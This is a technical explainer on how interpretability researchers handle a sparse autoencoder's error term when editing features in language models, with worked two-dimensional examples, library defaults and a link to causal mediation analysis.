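# Freezing or Recomputing the Sparse Autoencoder Error Term When a Model's Activations Are Edited

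## Sparse autoencoders, their error term, and what it means to edit a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from the many thousands it has learned. Researchers call these directions features. SAEs are popular in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because many features match something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a plural subject or a bug in code.

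A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is never exact. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction is a vector called the error term. Researchers can ignore it if they only want to know which features are active, but not if they change a feature to see how the model's output responds, because the model computes its output from the complete activation, which includes the error term. They can either keep the error term at its value from before the change or recompute it afterwards. Published methods differ on this, and some papers cover the choice in a single sentence.

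### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give a compact account of what one layer does. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each token position separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

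$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{in}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{in}}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far. (In Pythia, a family of small open models used in several examples below, the MLP also takes $x_{\text{in}}$ as its input, which makes no difference here.) An activation is the value of such a vector at one place in the model and one token position. Because each layer adds to the stream, a change at layer 3 reaches every layer after it. The altered vector carries forward, and the later attention and MLP sublayers respond to it.

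*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the individual coordinates of these vectors, or neurons, rarely have a readable meaning. SAEs offer a different set of units for reading the vectors.

### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE works on activations from one place in the model and has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector specific to that feature, then adding a bias. Most features should play no part in any given activation, so a selection rule sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining scores are the coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature is active.

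*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines three commonly used selection rules. ReLU keeps every positive score. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores. If four features have scores of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.1, ReLU gives them coefficients of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 on every feature keeps only 2.0 and 0.9, and TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only 2.0. Under ReLU, a coefficient grows smoothly from zero as its score rises, but under JumpReLU and TopK it jumps from zero to about the cutoff when the score passes the cutoff. A small change in the activation can therefore produce a large change in the coefficients, which matters when an edit sends altered activations into other SAEs.

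The decoder multiplies each coefficient $c_i$ by its feature's direction $v_i$, adds up the results and adds a fixed bias $b$. The outcome is the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i v_i + b$$

SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation closely while keeping the coefficients few or small, and these two goals conflict. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A weaker penalty on the coefficients would have reduced the error but left more active features to interpret.

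The error term is the activation minus its reconstruction, which gives the identity behind everything that follows:

$$x = \hat{x}(x) + \epsilon(x)$$

For any activation $x$ and any SAE, however bad, the reconstruction and the error term add up to $x$, because the error term is defined as the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction. The error term is a vector with the same dimension as $x$, and it is not broken down into named parts. It is also a function of $x$. The encoder computes its coefficients from $x$, so a different activation generally has a different reconstruction and a different error term.

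### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE and a different target. Instead of reconstructing the vector it receives, it takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output as a sparse sum of features. Its error term is the gap between the true output and the predicted one:

$$\epsilon_{\text{TC}}(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

An SAE's error is the part of an activation vector that its features don't capture, while a transcoder's error is the difference between its output and that of the MLP it imitates. When the input changes, recomputing an SAE's error requires only the new activation and the SAE, but recomputing a transcoder's error also requires running the original MLP on the new input.

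Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders because SAEs make it hard to follow a computation through an MLP. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how a feature before the MLP affects one after it means accounting for all of them. Transcoder features replace the neurons, and the weights alone then give part of the connection between an earlier feature and a later one. McDougall and colleagues also train a variant with an added linear map from input to output, so the features model only the nonlinear part. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature at one layer contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The error at a layer is still the true MLP output minus the total prediction.

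### The common edits

Editing a feature means replacing its coefficient $c_i$ with a new value $c_i'$. This changes the reconstruction by $(c_i' - c_i)\,v_i$, only along that feature's direction. Published edits differ mainly in how researchers choose the new value.

Zero ablation removes a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. Mean ablation, a milder edit, sets the coefficient to a reference average instead. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) applied zero ablation to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Before the edit, the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one feature at every position but the first raised that to 0.403. Zeroing another feature barely moved the probability, although it changed the activations four times as much, so the size of an edit is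 a poor guide to its effect.

Clamping sets a feature's coefficient to a fixed value regardless of the input. This value can be negative, although the encoder never produces negative coefficients. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest value on the SAE's training data, at every token position, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They found that interesting results usually required values outside the feature's normal range, but that extreme values, around a hundred times the observed maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They call clamping "feature steering". Other papers, including Guo and colleagues', use "steering" only for adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, regardless of the feature's current coefficient.

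Patching replaces a feature's coefficient with its value from another prompt. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A researcher runs the model on "The teachers", records a feature's coefficient, and inserts it while the model processes "The teacher". If the measure shifts towards "are", the feature causally affects the model's choice of verb. Because the inserted value occurs on real text, patching avoids the unnatural magnitudes of clamping, but it requires a suitable second prompt. When there is only one prompt, Marks and colleagues use zero ablation.

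### Why researchers keep the error term

All of these edits change the reconstruction, and the simplest way to apply one would be to replace the activation with the edited reconstruction and leave out the error term. Leaving it out makes the model's predictions worse even when the researcher edits nothing, so the effect is easy to measure. Marks and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. They then replaced the activation with the unedited reconstruction, without the error term, one layer at a time, and recorded the rise in the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

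| Layer | Variance explained | Average active features | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 59 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 85% | 54 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 96% | 108 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 96% | 68 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 88% | 61 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 90% | 72 | 0.55 |

Although the features explain 85 to 96 percent of the variance in the activations, the part they miss has a large effect on the loss. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, a rise of 0.24 means that the probability of the correct next token falls to 79 percent of its former value on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.58 means that it falls to 56 percent. Layers 2 and 3 have the highest explained variance, yet no layer has a larger rise in loss than layer 3. Explained variance weights each direction in the activation by how much it varies, so the small part that the features miss can lie in directions on which later layers depend heavily.

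Marks and colleagues also express the same damage as 92 to 97 percent of the loss "recovered", but this is measured against the loss after zeroing the whole activation, which wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their SAEs for the outputs of single sublayers raise the loss much less, by 0.01 to 0.05 for attention and 0.06 to 0.15 for MLPs. This is probably because a sublayer's output is only one addition to the residual stream, whereas a residual-stream SAE has to account for everything the stream carries at that point.

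An increase in loss this large seriously confounds an experiment on a single feature. Suppose a researcher zeroes a feature at layer 3, runs the model on the edited reconstruction alone and finds that the loss rises by 0.60. Nearly all of that increase would have occurred with the feature untouched. The researcher could reasonably subtract the damage by comparing against the unedited reconstruction, but both runs would then use a model that predicts text noticeably worse than the real one, and the feature may matter more or less in that model than in the intact one.

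Adding the error term back to an unedited reconstruction gives exactly the original activation, so the model's output is unchanged. Any difference after an edit is therefore due to the edit. When Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature, they split the activation into reconstruction and error, change one coefficient, and "leave the error term unchanged". Guo and colleagues also keep the error term.

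The error probably contains some of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. They caution that several broader features can together identify a place that has no feature of its own, so the missing boroughs need not all be in the error. Marks and colleagues include error terms in their sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of the features that cause a behavior, so that the graphs also cover what the features leave out.

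The case for keeping the error grows stronger when reconstructions replace activations at several layers at once. As Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReSAE*, the first replacement alters the residual stream, so the next SAE receives an input unlike those it was trained on, reconstructs it less well, and adds a further deviation to the input of the SAE after it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with transcoders. When they substituted their largest cross-layer transcoder for all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of their test prompts. Correcting each layer by its error on the given prompt, while holding attention patterns and normalization fixed, made the match exact as long as nothing was edited.

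### The edited layer and the later layers

When researchers edit a feature and keep the error term, they can either freeze the error or recompute it. Suppose the original activation is $x$, with error $\epsilon(x)$, and a researcher changes one feature's coefficient. The frozen error is the original $\epsilon(x)$. To recompute the error, the researcher runs the SAE on the edited activation and subtracts the resulting reconstruction from that activation. The result can differ from $\epsilon(x)$ because the encoder may return coefficients other than those the researcher set.

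The same choice comes up at each later layer that has its own SAE or transcoder. The model itself has no error terms. After an edit, it computes a new activation at the next layer, which the SAE there splits into a new reconstruction and a new error. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighboring layers of small Pythia models. In 74 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the pair, the edit changed which features the next layer's SAE selected, and the error term there also changed. A researcher can let that error change, as it does when the model runs, or hold it at its old value so that only the later features change.

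Until recently, few models had enough SAEs for researchers to often face a choice about the error terms after the edited layer. McDougall and colleagues have since released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone who uses the full set and edits a feature in an early layer has to decide what to do with the error term in that layer and in every later one.

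## The error term at the edited layer: three procedures that are easily confused

Researchers can carry out the instruction "edit a feature, then add the error back" in several ways, depending on when they compute the error and from which activation. If they compute it from the original activation after the edit, adding it back cancels the edit. If they compute it before the edit and keep it, the edit takes effect. They can also run the SAE again on the edited activation, which leaves that activation unchanged but may identify different features in it.

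A two-dimensional example is enough to tell these apart. Take an SAE with two features, whose directions are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each feature's encoder vector equals its direction, the selection rule is ReLU, and there are no biases. For the activation $x = (2, 1)$, the SAE gives

$$c_1 = 1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 1 = 2, \qquad c_2 = 0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2$$

$$\hat{x} = 2v_1 + 2v_2 = (3.2,\ 1.6), \qquad \epsilon(x) = x - \hat{x} = (-1.2,\ -0.6)$$

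The reconstruction overshoots because the two directions overlap and the encoder counts the overlap twice. A trained SAE should have a smaller error, but a large one makes the differences between the three procedures easy to see. Suppose a researcher wants to set feature 1 to zero and leave feature 2 alone.

### Computing the error too late

Changing feature $i$ from $c_i$ to $c_i'$ turns the reconstruction into $\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + (c_i' - c_i)\,v_i$. Suppose the researcher's code makes this change first, then subtracts the edited reconstruction from the original activation, treats the difference as the error and adds it back:

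$$\hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}') = x$$

This procedure undoes the edit for any SAE, any number of edited features and any size of edit, because the supposed error cancels the whole change. In the example, the edited reconstruction is $2v_2 = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it from the original activation $(2, 1)$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, and adding the difference back gives $(2, 1)$ again.

If a script zeroes a coefficient in place before computing the error from the same array, every ablation does nothing. The faulty code still passes the usual sanity check, which is to run the model with the SAE attached and no edit, and confirm that the output hasn't changed. The researcher may then conclude that the feature has no causal role. A better test is to edit an active feature and confirm that the activation has moved by $(c_i' - c_i)\,v_i$.

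The developers of SAELens, an open-source library for training and running SAEs, warn about this in a comment in the source code of an older release. Unless a separate, unedited pass supplies the error, they write, "the output with error term will always equal input". (A similar cancellation can occur in gradients, so the same code also blocks gradients from flowing through the error.)

### Keeping the error from before the edit

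If the researcher computes the error from the untouched activation and then holds it fixed, the new activation is

$$x' = \hat{x}' + \epsilon(x) = \hat{x} + (c_i' - c_i)\,v_i + \epsilon(x) = x + (c_i' - c_i)\,v_i$$

The old reconstruction and the frozen error add up to $x$, so neither appears in the result. Freezing the error at the edited layer is the same as adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. In the example, $(2, 1) - 2\,(1, 0) = (0, 1)$.

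The researcher therefore needs only the feature's current coefficient, its new coefficient and its direction, and doesn't have to compute the error. The overall quality of the SAE doesn't affect the edited activation either. If two SAEs share a feature direction and give it the same coefficient, zeroing that feature has the same result with both, even if one reconstructs activations well and the other badly.

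With the error frozen, the common edits differ only in how much of the feature's direction $v_i$ they add. Zero ablation adds $-c_i v_i$, which is zero on tokens where the feature is inactive. Clamping to a value $C$ adds $(C - c_i)\,v_i$, which varies by token. Steering in the narrower sense adds the same multiple of $v_i$ at every token. On a prompt where the feature is never active, clamping it to $C$ is the same as adding $C v_i$.

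Templeton and colleagues keep the error unchanged when they clamp features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so their edits also amount to adding a direction. The edits can therefore be compared fairly with directions from other sources, and the paper includes a small comparison of this kind. The researchers took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked. For each, they built another direction from a few example texts by subtracting the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. This direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases. In the other five, which included features for secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature steered the model usefully. Choosing cases where the feature already worked favors features, and the researchers acknowledge that other methods might do as well with more examples. Because the error term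 cancels out of the edit, any advantage the features had came from the directions the SAE found.

### Encoding the edited activation again

Suppose the researcher now runs the SAE on the edited activation, $(0, 1)$. Feature 1 scores 0, as intended. Feature 2 scores $0.6 \cdot 0 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 0.8$, although the researcher meant to hold it at 2. The new reconstruction is $0.8\,v_2 = (0.48, 0.64)$, and the recomputed error is $(-0.48, 0.36)$. These sum to $(0, 1)$ by definition, so the second encoding changes only how the activation is divided between reconstruction and error.

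The table sets the procedures side by side, along with the simpler edit that leaves the error out.

| Procedure | Coefficients | Reconstruction | Error | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 2) | (3.2, 1.6) | (−1.2, −0.6) | (2, 1) |
| Error computed too late | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, 1) |
| Frozen error | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (−1.2, −0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Edited activation encoded again | (0, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.64) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0, 1) |
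| Error left out | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | none | (1.2, 1.6) |

"Recomputing the error after the edit" could describe either the second row or the fourth, which is probably one reason people confuse them. The second row subtracts an edited reconstruction from an unedited activation, while the fourth subtracts the reconstruction of the edited activation from the edited activation itself.

To see why feature 2 moved, write $w_j$ for the encoder vector of feature $j$ and $s_j$ for its score before the selection rule applies. Adding $(c_i' - c_i)\,v_i$ to the activation changes every score:

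$$s_j' = s_j + (c_i' - c_i)\; w_j \cdot v_i$$

Another feature keeps its score only if its encoder vector is perpendicular to the edited direction. The edited feature, if it was active under ReLU, is recomputed at the value the researcher chose only if $w_i \cdot v_i = 1$ and that value isn't negative. In the example $w_2 \cdot v_1 = 0.6$, so removing two units of feature 1 also removes 1.2 units of feature 2. The missing $1.2\,v_2 = (0.72, 0.96)$ is added to the error term.

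A better encoder can avoid this in two dimensions. With encoder vectors $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ and the same directions, the SAE encodes $x$ as 1.25 and 1.25 and reconstructs it perfectly. Zeroing feature 1 then yields $(0.75, 1)$, and a second encoding gives 0 and 1.25, as the researcher wanted. But this cannot work for every feature of an SAE that has more features than dimensions, as SAEs usually do. With $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, the dot products $w_j \cdot v_i$ form an $m \times m$ matrix whose rank is at most $d$. If each edit changed only its own feature's score, and by the right amount, that matrix would be the identity, which has rank $m$. So when $m$ is larger than $d$, some edits must change other features' scores or change their own by the wrong amount.

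Spillover doesn't always change the coefficients, because most features are inactive on any given token and their scores can move a long way while staying below the cutoff. Near the cutoff, though, a small shift can switch a feature on or off. If feature 2 had a JumpReLU threshold of 1, its score of 0.8 after the edit would switch it off, and the entire activation $(0, 1)$ would become error. Under TopK, when an ablated feature drops out of the top $k$, another has to take its place, so a second encoding can include a feature that was inactive before the edit and that the researcher never touched.

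The spillover grows in proportion to the size of the edit. Clamping feature 1 to 20 in the example gives the activation $(20, 1)$, where feature 2 has a coefficient of 12.8 instead of 2. Even a slight overlap matters at the strengths Templeton and colleagues use. If a feature goes from zero to ten times its maximum $M$, another feature whose encoder vector has a dot product of 0.05 with the first feature's direction gains half of $M$ in score.

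If a feature is clamped to a negative value, encoding the edited activation again can never recover that value, because the encoder doesn't return negative coefficients. For example, setting feature 1 to −1 makes the activation $(-1, 1)$. The SAE then gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0 and feature 2 a coefficient of 0.2, so the error is $(-1.12, 0.84)$ and contains most of the edited activation.

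A researcher who says "we changed only feature 1" is right about the coefficients used in the edit, but may be wrong about the coefficients the SAE computes from the edited activation. That activation, $(0, 1)$, equals zero times $v_1$, plus two times $v_2$, plus the frozen error, but the SAE decomposes it differently. The rest of the model receives only the vector, so its output can't show which decomposition is better. The experiment shows the effect of subtracting two units of $v_1$. Calling this the effect of removing feature 1 while feature 2 stays the same requires accepting the frozen coefficients as the right description of the edited activation.

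One could instead look for an activation on which the SAE returns 0 and 2, such as $(0, 2.5)$ in the example. Reaching it from $(2, 1)$ requires a step of $(-2, 1.5)$, which is longer than the original edit and doesn't follow the direction of feature 1. In general, an intervention can't both follow a feature's direction and hold the other coefficients fixed as the encoder measures them. Adding the direction is simpler and doesn't require a search, though it makes sense to encode the result once and report which other features' coefficients changed.

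Transcoders largely avoid this problem at the edited layer. A transcoder encodes the MLP's input, while editing one of its features changes the MLP's output. Because the input stays the same, encoding it again gives the original coefficients and the same gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, so the frozen and recomputed errors are equal. Computing the error too late still cancels the edit, as it does with an SAE.

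### Which prompt's error to keep when patching

Patching raises a further question, because there are two prompts and each has its own error. Call the prompt on which the model is running the recipient, and the prompt that supplies the new coefficients the donor. Their activations at the edited layer are $x_r = \hat{x}_r + \epsilon_r$ and $x_d = \hat{x}_d + \epsilon_d$. A researcher who patches feature $i$ can keep the recipient's error or bring the donor's error along:

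$$\text{recipient's error:} \quad x_r + (c_i^d - c_i^r)\,v_i$$

$$\text{donor's error:} \quad x_r + (c_i^d - c_i^r)\,v_i + (\epsilon_d - \epsilon_r)$$

Patching with the recipient's error again only adds a multiple of the feature's direction. Using the donor's error also adds the difference between the two errors, which can be larger than the effect of the feature itself. Suppose the recipient is the earlier activation $(2, 1)$ and the donor is $(0, 2)$, with coefficients 0 and 1.6 and error $(-0.96, 0.72)$. Patching feature 1 gives $(0, 1)$ with the recipient's error and $(0.24, 2.32)$ with the donor's. If the model's output changes when the donor's error is used, the researcher can't tell how much of the change is due to the feature.

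Keeping the recipient's error also has a drawback. Suppose the features capture only part of the information that a subject is plural, and the error contains the rest. If we patch the features from "The teachers" into a run on "The teacher", the features match the plural but the error still matches the singular, so the effect on the verb will probably be smaller than if all the information had changed. This smaller effect correctly measures what the features contribute, but not the total contribution of grammatical number.

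Marks and colleagues treat the error as its own node, which makes its handling explicit. When they patch a feature, they leave the error at the same location at its recipient value, and when they patch the error, they leave the features there at their recipient values. They measure the effect of the donor's error separately, so it can't be included in the result for a feature.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also keep the recipient's error, though they don't present this as a choice when describing the edit. (They call the recipient the "source", a word that other papers use for the donor.) They study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. To change a name or the order of the names, they subtract some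 of the recipient's active features from its activation and add some of the donor's. The rest of the recipient's activation, including the error, stays in place.

They then compare the result with what happens when the donor's whole activation replaces the recipient's. That sets a demanding standard. Even if an edit swaps every feature, it produces

$$\hat{x}_d + \epsilon_r = x_d - (\epsilon_d - \epsilon_r)$$

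and so misses the donor's activation by the difference between the two errors. In the numerical example, swapping both features gives $(-0.24, 0.68)$, still well short of the donor's $(0, 2)$. An SAE that leaves task information in its error will tend to do worse on this test. This seems fair, since the test asks how well the features can control the model. SAEs did in fact control it less well than dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues had built with the help of labels for the names and their order.

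The same paper also has two tests that treat the error in opposite ways. To test whether the reconstructions are sufficient for the task, the researchers replace activations with their reconstructions and drop the error. To test whether the reconstructions are necessary, they keep each prompt's error and replace the reconstruction with its average over the dataset. If the model then does as badly as it does when they replace the entire activation with the average, the errors contain little information needed for the task.

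Leaving the error out while patching makes a benchmark hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect bad features or a bad reconstruction. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows how much this could matter. The benchmark patches features in GPT-2 Small to test, for example, whether an edit can change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent. It also measures how much knowledge of the cities the model retains when it runs on reconstructed activations without any edit. At layer 1, these knowledge scores range from 0 to 100, depending on the method and the dataset. Where the score is close to zero, even a perfect country feature could hardly pass a patching test that omits the error, because the model has lost its knowledge of the city before any edit is made.

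### What the libraries do by default

In SAELens, the treatment of the error depends on a setting called `use_error_term`, which is off by default in the older release.

When the setting is on, that release encodes the incoming activation twice. The first pass goes through hooks, where a user's code can read or change values, so it includes any edit to the coefficients. The second pass skips the hooks and yields a clean reconstruction. The library subtracts the clean reconstruction from the incoming activation and adds the difference to the edited reconstruction, which is the frozen-error procedure. In a patching experiment, the recipient's error therefore stays in place unless the user overwrites it. The error is frozen only with respect to edits at that SAE. The library computes it from the activation that arrives during the current run, so an edit at an earlier layer can change it.

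The older release has an exception for gated SAEs, which use one score to decide whether a feature is active and another to decide how strongly. For these, the second pass goes through the coefficient hooks again, so an ablation made there enters both the reconstruction and the supposedly clean copy, and its effects cancel. According to a comment above it, this branch still needs tests, and the library's class for training SAEs does not allow gated SAEs to be combined with error terms. Anyone reproducing an older result with a gated SAE should check whether the edit had any effect.

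SAELens' *Usage Guide*, which covers the current version, describes the same setting and a separate hook that can zero the error or replace it with a donor's. But the guide's standard ablation example, which zeroes one feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, doesn't turn the setting on, so it removes the error along with the feature. In the two-dimensional example, making the edit without the error moves the activation by $(-0.8, 0.6)$ instead of the intended $(-2, 0)$. The second coordinate changes even though feature 1 has no component there.

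Another example in the guide uses NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal values. The example zeroes the ten strongest features at each token position and replaces the layer's output with a reconstruction decoded from the remaining features, again without the error. To keep the error, a user would have to decode the original coefficients before zeroing any of them, subtract that reconstruction from the activation, and add the difference to the edited reconstruction.

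## The error term at later layers: total effect and effect through features

At the edited layer, freezing and recomputing the error give the rest of the model the same vector. At later layers, the two procedures yield different vectors, so the model's output can differ too.

### The two parts of a later activation's change

Write $y$ for a later activation before the edit and $y'$ for the activation the model computes there afterwards. The SAE at that layer splits them into $y = \hat{y} + \epsilon$ and $y' = \hat{y}' + \epsilon'$. Subtracting one from the other gives

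$$y' - y = (\hat{y}' - \hat{y}) + (\epsilon' - \epsilon)$$

The first part is the change in the reconstruction and the second is the change in the error.

Recomputing the later error keeps both parts, because the new reconstruction and the new error add up to $y'$ and the model continues exactly as it would with no SAE at that layer. When an edit keeps the edited layer's error, Guo and colleagues write the output as $F(H + \Delta)$, where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta$ is the edit and $F$ is everything the original model computes from that point on. The total effect is $F(H + \Delta) - F(H)$. For a small edit, this is roughly $\Delta \cdot \nabla F(H)$, which takes one backward pass to compute. Neither expression involves a later SAE, so a researcher can measure the total effect without a dictionary for any later layer.

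Freezing the later error keeps only the first part. The later activation becomes

$$\hat{y}' + \epsilon = y' - (\epsilon' - \epsilon)$$

which is the model's own activation minus the change in the error. The resulting change in the output is the effect through features.

To extend the two-dimensional example from the previous section to a later layer, suppose the block between the two layers passes its input on unchanged and the later layer uses the same two-feature dictionary. The researcher has zeroed feature 1 and frozen the error at the edited layer, so the activation there has changed from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$.

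| At the later layer | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (3.2, 1.6) | (0.48, 0.64) | (−2.72, −0.96) |
| Error | (−1.2, −0.6) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0.72, 0.96) |

With the later error recomputed, the activation is $(0, 1)$. With the error frozen, it is $(0.48, 0.64) + (-1.2, -0.6) = (-0.72, 0.04)$.

If the model's output is the second coordinate, the total effect is 0 and the effect through features is −0.96. The reconstruction's second coordinate falls by 0.96, and unless the researcher freezes the error, the error's second coordinate rises by 0.96 and cancels the fall. If the output is the first coordinate, the total effect is −2 and the effect through features is −2.72. The difference of 0.72 is again the change in the error.

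The error's change, $(0.72, 0.96)$, is the same spillover onto feature 2 as at the edited layer. At the edited layer it affected only the description of the activation, but freezing the error at the later layer changes the activation itself, which affects everything after that layer.

Freezing can also make an effect too small. Suppose the later SAE had only feature 1. It would reconstruct $(2, 1)$ as $(2, 0)$ and leave $(0, 1)$ as error. An edit that changed only the second coordinate would change only the error, so the effect through features would be zero however strongly the output depended on that coordinate.

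A TopK SAE can produce a large gap even when the edit is tiny. When one feature enters the selection and another leaves, the reconstruction gains one direction at about the size of the cutoff and loses another. Li proves that these two features change the reconstruction by at least the cutoff times the distance between their directions, less a term that shrinks with the shift in the encoder's scores. With a cutoff of 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1, that is about 1.41. If the activation itself has moved by only 0.01, the error must change by nearly 1.41 in the opposite direction. Freezing the error leaves the jump in place with nothing to cancel it. (How often this happens in trained models, and how much it matters, is a question for measurement.)

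The gap also depends on whether the dictionary covers the whole residual stream or only one sublayer's output. Take an MLP whose input goes from $u$ to $u'$. If its transcoder's error is frozen, its output becomes

$$\text{MLP}(u) + \text{TC}(u') - \text{TC}(u)$$

so the transcoder predicts the MLP's response to the edit. Meanwhile the edit also travels along the residual stream past the MLP, and freezing does nothing to it there. The "effect through features" in such a setup includes this route, although it passes through no feature of that dictionary.

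### Leaving the error out or setting it to an average

Researchers sometimes remove the later error, or set it to its average over a dataset, as Marks and colleagues do with nodes outside a circuit. Both methods stop the error from responding to the edit, as freezing does, but they also change the run without the edit.

The table shows when this matters. It uses an average error of $(-0.8, -0.2)$ and adds a third possible output, $\max(0,\ y_2 - 1)$, which stays at zero until the second coordinate exceeds 1 and then rises with it. In each row, the later error is treated the same way in both runs, and the last three columns give the change in each output.

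| Later error | Activation without edit | Activation with edit | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Threshold output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen | (2, 1) | (−0.72, 0.04) | −2.72 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Set to average | (2.4, 1.4) | (−0.32, 0.44) | −2.72 | −0.96 | −0.4 |
| Left out | (3.2, 1.6) | (0.48, 0.64) | −2.72 | −0.96 | −0.6 |

The last three rows are equal when the output is a single coordinate, because any constant added to both activations cancels in the difference. The threshold output depends on where the activation starts, so the same change in the features has no effect when the error is frozen and an effect of −0.6 when it is left out.

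The agreement also disappears if a researcher removes the error only in the edited run and compares the result with the intact model. The activation then goes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.48, 0.64)$, a change of $(-1.52, -0.36)$. This is the features' change, $(-2.72, -0.96)$, plus $(1.2, 0.6)$ from removing the old error. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the same warning about the edited layer.

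### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians and epidemiologists worked out these distinctions long before SAEs existed, in studying how a cause such as a drug affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself alter how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the extra aspirin. Isolating the direct effect requires holding aspirin intake fixed. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect with intake held at a level the researcher chooses, and the natural direct effect is its effect with intake held at the level each patient would have taken without the drug.

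The natural and controlled direct effects can differ completely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at its untreated level of zero, where the drug does nothing. Holding aspirin at some positive dose instead gives a nonzero controlled direct effect.

Let $a^*$ be the reference level of the cause, $a$ its new level, $M(a)$ the value the mediator takes at that level, and $Y(a, m)$ the outcome when the cause is $a$ and the mediator is $m$. In the notation of Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the effects for one individual are

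$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a^*, M(a^*)) \\
\text{controlled direct effect at } m &= Y(a, m) - Y(a^*, m) \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(a, M(a^*)) - Y(a^*, M(a^*))
\end{aligned}$$

In the SAE case, the individual is a prompt, the cause is the feature's coefficient at the edited layer, and the mediator is the later error. Let $g$ be the output as a function of the later activation. The table translates each effect into these terms and gives the question it answers. It also includes Pearl's natural indirect effect, in which the cause stays at its reference level and only the mediator changes.

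| Effect | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $g(\hat{y}' + \epsilon') - g(\hat{y} + \epsilon)$ | How does the output change if the researcher makes the edit and the model then runs normally? |
| Natural direct effect (effect through features) | $g(\hat{y}' + \epsilon) - g(\hat{y} + \epsilon)$ | How does it change if the later features respond, but the later error stays as it was on this prompt before the edit? |
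| Controlled direct effect at $e$ | $g(\hat{y}' + e) - g(\hat{y} + e)$ | How much does the features' response matter when the later error equals $e$ in both runs? |
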